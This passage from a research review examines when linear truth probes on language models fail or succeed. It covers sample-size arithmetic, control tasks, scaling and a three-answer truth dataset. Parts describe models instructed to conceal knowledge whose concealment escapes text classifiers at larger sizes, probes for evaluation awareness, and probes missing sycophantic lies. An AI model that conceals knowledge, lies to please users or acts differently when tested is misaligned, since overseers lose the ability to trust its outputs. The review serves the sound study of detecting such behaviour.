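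Results about how a model uses its truth direction may carry over less well. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions, for example, the gap between logistic regression and the mass-mean probe was large at 13B but almost gone at 70B.

The same caution applies to a finding by Ying and colleagues. They steered a model with directions specific to one kind of truth and with general directions that work across all kinds. Most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers over wrong ones more strongly, whereas the general directions had the opposite effect. They suggest general directions are useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour. They ran this experiment only on the 8B model, although most of their other evidence comes from the 70B one.

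### Models that know more than people

None of these comparisons involves a model that knows much more than people do, and Burns has argued that such a model may differ in an important way. He guessed that the language models of 2022 represented roughly what a person would say is true, and nothing closer to the truth. This is enough to predict human writing. A much stronger model might also represent its own conclusion about whether a statement is true, which could differ from the human one. The two features would agree on every question that people can answer correctly, like the human simulator and the direct translator in Christiano and his co-authors' thought experiment.

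If only one of the two exists in weak models, tests on those models can't show which one a probe has found. Mallen's quirky models don't help either, because people can easily check all their answers.

Burns also worried that a strong model may not evaluate the sentence at all. It could understand the world very well without connecting that understanding to statements in human language. He compared this to MuZero, a game-playing system whose superhuman concepts have no link to words. A probe on such a model would fail however capable the model was. If so, probing could work best at intermediate levels of capability, and results that improve from 1B to 70B parameters would not reliably predict results on larger models.

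Burns nevertheless expected that strong models would represent whether a statement is true, or that researchers could get them to. Suppose the prompt contains several questions that no person can answer, each followed by its correct answer. A model that can answer them should predict that the next answer will be correct too, and tracking whether the earlier answers were correct helps it do so. He put the chance that this works at about 75 to 80%, mostly because he thought small changes to the prompt or the training could bring it about. However, the argument only explains why a model would compute the truth, not why it would store it in a form that a simple probe can read.

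Burns proposed telling the two features apart by using questions that are too hard for people. A feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 0.5 on these questions, while one for the model's own view should often give probabilities near 0 or 1. The second result would rule out human opinion, but the feature could still represent something else, such as what a fictional expert would claim.

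He also thought that label-free methods should carry over better to stronger models, because they don't depend on what people know. Results on the quirky models provide some evidence on this. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap, less than any of the supervised methods. Because CCS needs no labels, they could also train it on questions of every difficulty in both characters' contexts, but it then recovered only 15%. CCS did have the advantage that it rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, so its results on Alice's questions were a good guide to its results on Bob's.

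### When the signal fades with size

Ashok and colleagues provide the clearest example of a result on small models that fails on large ones. They studied models that conceal what they know about a harmless topic, such as athletes or wars. The models wrote short stories about unrelated things, and a classifier had to tell from a story whether the model that wrote it was concealing knowledge. The classifier was a language model with 1 billion parameters that read only the text, so it was not a probe.

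On models with 7 to 12 billion parameters instructed to conceal knowledge, the classifier reached at most 73% accuracy after training on stories by the same model, compared with 50% for guessing. It mostly failed when both the model and the topic were new to it. Ten computer science students averaged 64% on an 8B Llama model, though they often disagreed about individual stories. On Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than guessing, even after training on the same model's stories, because it gave every story the same label. Classifiers with 8 and 70 billion parameters did no better.

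Accuracy also fell as models got larger within one family, Qwen3, which they tested from 0.6B to 32B parameters. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the GPT results, because OpenAI hasn't published the parameter counts of those models. Concealment that came from further training remained easy to detect at every size. In the smaller models, that training had made the stories less fluent and more repetitive, which probably made the concealment easier to detect.

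Ashok and colleagues don't explain why instructed concealment leaves fewer traces in larger models. Larger models may follow the instruction more precisely, avoiding the one topic without changing how they write about anything else. Since the stories contain no lies, a detector would then have little to find. In weaker models, the instruction may also affect unrelated text. If so, the signal in small models was a by-product of their limited ability and would be expected to fade in larger ones.

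The activations are different, because a model has to represent an instruction to follow it. Probes on a related signal do get better with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examines whether linear probes can tell if a model is being tested or in normal use, which earlier work had shown only for a single 70B model. Across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B, the signal grew with size as a power law, which the paper proposes using to forecast results for larger models. Such forecasts are risky far beyond 70B, because a probe's accuracy can't exceed 100% and the curve must eventually flatten.

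The two studies don't contradict each other, because recognising a test is different from concealing knowledge. The Llama and Qwen3 models that Ashok and colleagues used have public weights, so researchers could compare text and activations directly by training probes on the models' activations as they write the same stories. The probes would have to distinguish a model that conceals knowledge of a topic from one that follows a similar instruction but knows nothing about the topic. Detecting the instruction, which Kumar's probes could apparently do even at 1B parameters, wouldn't be enough.

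## When a probe fails, how can a weak model be told from a bad test?

Suppose a probe on a 3B model sorts true and false statements with 52% accuracy. The model may not know the facts, or it may know all of them and the researcher read the wrong layer, trained the probe on the wrong statements or tested it on too few. The table lists the usual explanations and a test for each.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
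|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the facts | Have it complete the statements, and choose between true and false versions | It does little better than guessing on both |
| It knows the facts but doesn't evaluate the statements | Put "Is the following correct?" before each one | The probe gets much better |
| The signal isn't linear | Train a small neural network on the same activations | The network works on new statements and the linear probe doesn't |
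| The probe reads the wrong layer or token | Try every layer and several tokens, and choose on a separate development set | The probe works somewhere else |
| The probe has overfitted | Compare training statements, new ones of the same kind, and other kinds | Accuracy is high on the training statements and drops on the others |
| The label-free method is at fault | Train a probe with labels on the same activations | The probe with labels works |
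| There are too few test statements | Calculate the margin of error | The margin is wide enough to hide a real effect |

A probe can fail for several reasons at once. On GPT-J, for example, a probe trained with labels beat CCS by 16 points, but it was also less accurate than on most of the other models. A label-free probe may also have found something other than truth, as in the "Banana" experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

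### What 200 statements can show

The number of test statements is the cheapest thing to check, because it takes only arithmetic. If a probe guesses on n statements, half of them true, its accuracy will be within

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

of 50% in 95% of studies. For 200 statements, this margin is 0.069, or about seven percentage points. Any accuracy between 43% and 57% is therefore compatible with guessing.

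If a model knows only a tenth of the facts, even a perfect probe would average at most 55% accuracy, by the formula given earlier, (1 + k)/2. With 200 statements, it would score above 57% in only about 29% of studies. In the rest, the researcher would report a failure even though the probe had found all of the model's knowledge.

To have an 80% chance of detecting these five points, a study needs

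n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

statements. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The required number rises steeply as the model's knowledge shrinks.

| Facts the model knows | Highest accuracy | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 3,140 |
| 10% | 55% | 780 |
| 20% | 60% | 190 |
| 32% | 66% | 75 |

These figures assume a perfect probe. A probe that picks up half of the available signal needs about four times as many statements. Comparing two models also takes more statements. A researcher needs about 1,560 per model to tell an accuracy of 50% on one from 55% on the other, if each model gets its own set.

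The formula treats every statement as separate evidence, but two sentences about the same city aren't separate, so it's safer to count facts than sentences. Choosing the best layer on the test data causes the opposite error by inflating the probe's accuracy. If probes on 32 layers produced independent random guesses for 200 statements, the best would score about 57% by luck. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but choosing the layer on a separate development set avoids the problem.

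### A signal in the wrong form

Putting a question before each statement makes judging the statement part of the task, which can show whether the model knew the facts but wasn't applying them. Poulis and colleagues found that this greatly improved transfer. But the model may then prepare its "yes" or "no" answer at the token where the probe reads, so the researcher should compare the probe with the output baseline to check whether it only detects what the model is about to write.

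To test for a non-linear signal, the researcher can replace the linear probe with a small neural network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes this check for small models trained on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of brackets. In one layer where the linear probe scored only 0.560, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.525. Where the linear probe had worked, the network was only slightly better (0.969 against 0.961). The probe's linear form therefore probably did not cause the poor result. When a network succeeds, the result needs more scrutiny than a linear probe's, because a network can more easily learn the task by itself.

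### Sixteen models and a third answer

A probe can also fail because it must choose between two answers when neither fits. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that common probes rest on three mistaken assumptions: that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line, that the researcher's labels match what the model knows, and that the last token holds the signal.

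The dataset has 22,655 statements about city locations, medicine uses and word meanings. Some concern things that don't exist ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate"), and the right answer for these is "neither" true nor false. The probes were tested on 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for guessing.

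One of the common probes was the mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean. It learned only from true and false statements and returned "neither" whenever its score was unusual or ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, one for each answer, and looks for the signal in every token of the sentence. They also tested an ordinary three-class support vector machine trained on the last token alone. The table shows how well each method transferred to the other two datasets, averaged over the models.

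| Method | Trained on cities (MCC) | Trained on medicines (MCC) | Trained on words (MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Three-class support vector machine | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The paper's headline figures for sAwMIL are higher (0.82, 0.88 and 0.86), but they leave out the statements on which it abstained, while the table includes them. In the table, sAwMIL is only two to four points ahead of the support vector machine, so most of the improvement over the mean-difference probe doesn't depend on reading extra tokens. sAwMIL also scored almost the same on the last token as on the whole sentence, so the last token did hold the signal in these short statements.

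The mean-difference probe more likely scored low because it confidently classified many invented statements as true or false, and its training data contained no such statements. Its low scores therefore don't show that it can't separate true from false statements about familiar facts. They do matter for weak models, because a probe may give confident answers about facts that were absent from the model's training data.

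The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. When trained and tested on word meanings, the mean-difference probe scored between 0.36 and 0.42 on all 16 models, and sAwMIL between 0.83 and 0.93, not counting abstentions. Even the 3B Llama models reached 0.85 and 0.86 with sAwMIL.

Probes did transfer better in larger models, but how much better depended on what they were trained on. The next table shows sAwMIL's scores on medicines after training on cities or on words.

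| Model | Trained on cities (MCC) | Trained on words (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Training the probe on words instead of cities nearly doubles the 3B base model's score on statements about medicines and reduces its gap to the 8B model from 0.24 to 0.03. So the 3B model is not too weak to judge these statements, as the city data alone might suggest. Between the two tuned Llama models, a gap of 0.12 remains even with the better training data. Each score comes from the layer that did best on the test, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

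The study also shows that a careless test of knowledge can mislead. When the researchers asked the base version of Mistral-7B to pick an answer from a numbered list, it didn't choose a valid option for any statement. Yet sAwMIL scored 0.99 on the city statements in the same model. Base models haven't learned to follow such instructions, so unfinished sentences are a fairer test of their knowledge.

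### Failure in a capable model

The best evidence that a probe can fail even when the model isn't weak comes from failures on a strong model. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with the four kinds of statement from the last section, about 1,200 of each, and with 4,000 ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. Probes modelled on earlier studies failed too.

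The sycophantic lies are those from the last section, where the model gave up its own answer for the user's. (The AUROC of 0.62 reported there comes from a separate comparison with stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting.) The model switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of questions, mostly when it was unsure of its first answer, so some of the supposed lies might have been honest changes of mind. To check this, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or only those where it had been confident. Both filters gave essentially the same result.

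That makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. The linear probe trained on all the kinds together succeeded, so the signal was also linear and present where the researchers looked. Of the explanations in the table, only overfitting remains. Each probe had learned something that held for its own kind of statement but not for sycophantic lies.

The other kind of lie is "expectation-inverted". The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as a lie because the user expected a falsehood. This definition is debatable, since someone who looks for literal truth would label the same statements the other way round. A probe trained on Ying's labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. Reversing its answers would raise the score to 0.72, so the probe had learned a good deal about truth, but with the opposite sign.

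A stronger model didn't solve the problem, as the pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B. But the probe's settings could change the comparison between models. In the two Qwen2.5 models, instruction tuning seemed to separate sycophancy from other kinds of truth only when Ying and colleagues used the stronger regularisation.

They also tested whether probes for different kinds of truth point in the same direction. The usual measure, cosine similarity, compares two lists of weights and treats every number equally. But the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192, and weights along the other directions hardly affect the scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used the similarity

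aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem to disagree strongly. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second, the correlation between the scores is 0.998. The probes rank nearly all statements alike.

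This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for cosine similarity. The close fit isn't very surprising, because a probe whose scores match those of a good probe must also do well. But it shows why finding two probes at right angles is weak evidence that a model lacks a common representation of truth.

Overfitting can occur without a probe. Liu and colleagues, whose probe trained on TruthfulQA failed on other datasets, also fine-tuned the whole 7B model on the same questions. Its accuracy was 79.5% on TruthfulQA but 56.5% on other datasets, nearly as low as the probe's and worse than asking the original model. The narrow training data was therefore a problem even for a method that could change every weight.

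### When a weak model seems to succeed

A weak model can also produce a result that looks too good. A probe has thousands of weights, and with enough labels it can learn a task that the model never performed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied grammar, where a probe reads a word's activation and names its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. They reasoned that the model has no information about random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

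selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still uses this definition. If a probe got 95% on the real task and 90% on random labels, its selectivity would be only five points, and we could learn little about the model from the 95%.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as neural-network probes and more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer, but substantially less selective.

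One weakness of control tasks is that a high score may partly reflect the model's activations, if they identify each word so clearly that random labels are easy to attach to them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method got 74% of the random labels right, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that becomes accurate only after seeing many examples needs more bits, so the measure penalises memorising.

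For a truth probe, the control could give each city a random label and keep it in every sentence about that city. If no city appears in both the training and the test data, memorising the labels can't help, so splitting the data by city removes much of the danger. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each city-country pair in one part of the data, which prevents a probe from memorising the pair but not from learning something about the country.

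Control tasks can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning will work when pasted into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so that only the position still helps predict them. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher who suspects that a truth probe detects negation instead of truth could shuffle the labels separately within the plain and the negated statements.

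Text-only baselines, such as the word-only classifiers described earlier, test whether shortcuts in the wording could explain a probe's score. If the baseline scores 0.80 on the same statements, a probe score of 0.82 is very little evidence about the model. Plausibility is harder to rule out than wording, as the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues showed. Another check, used by Bao and colleagues, is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and see what the probe can do by itself.

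### Screening models for a new study

A researcher can run most of these tests before the main experiment. The order matters because a later result is hard to interpret if an earlier test has failed.

1. Measure how many of the test facts each model knows, by completion and by recognition. For a study of lying, also measure how often the model lies when told to.
2. Work out the highest score this knowledge allows and how many statements the study needs.
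3. Train a probe with labels on easy statements that every candidate knows, and use a development set to choose the layer and token.
4. Train a probe with labels on the kind of statement the study is about, along with a control task and a text-only baseline.
5. Run the method or transfer test that the study is meant to examine.

The following example, including its models and all their numbers, is invented. Researchers test whether a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about where companies are headquartered. They use 800 test statements, half of them true, each about a different company. A word-only classifier classifies 51% of the statements correctly.

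| Invented model | Companies known | Highest accuracy | AUROC on easy city statements | Accuracy of a probe trained on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.5B | 10% | 55% | 0.96 | 53% |
| B, 8B | 60% | 80% | 0.98 | 76% |
| C, 32B | 90% | 95% | 0.61 at the full stop, 0.98 one token later | 92% one token later |

The researcher should drop model A from this study. Its result on the easy statements shows that the probe works, but the model knows too few of the companies. Even a perfect probe would have only about an 80% chance of beating guesswork on 800 statements, and a realistic one would have a much lower chance. If the probe trained on cities failed here, the researcher would learn nothing about transfer. Model A could still be useful with better-known companies.

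Model B is worth keeping. It has learned the facts about 480 of the 800 companies, and on those alone the margin of error is about 4.5 points. If the probe trained on cities got 51% of these statements right, that would mean the direction learned from cities doesn't carry over to companies, because the probe trained on companies shows that the information is there in linear form. The next step would be training the probe on more varied data rather than using a larger model.

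Model C is also worth keeping if the researcher probes the token after the full stop, because a failure at the full stop itself would only show that the probe was in the wrong place. A failure one token later would mean the same as a failure on model B, and failures on both models would make a weak model an even less likely explanation.

If the transfer worked on C and failed on B, capability might be the reason, but C also knows 240 more of the companies. The researcher should first compare the two models on the companies both know.
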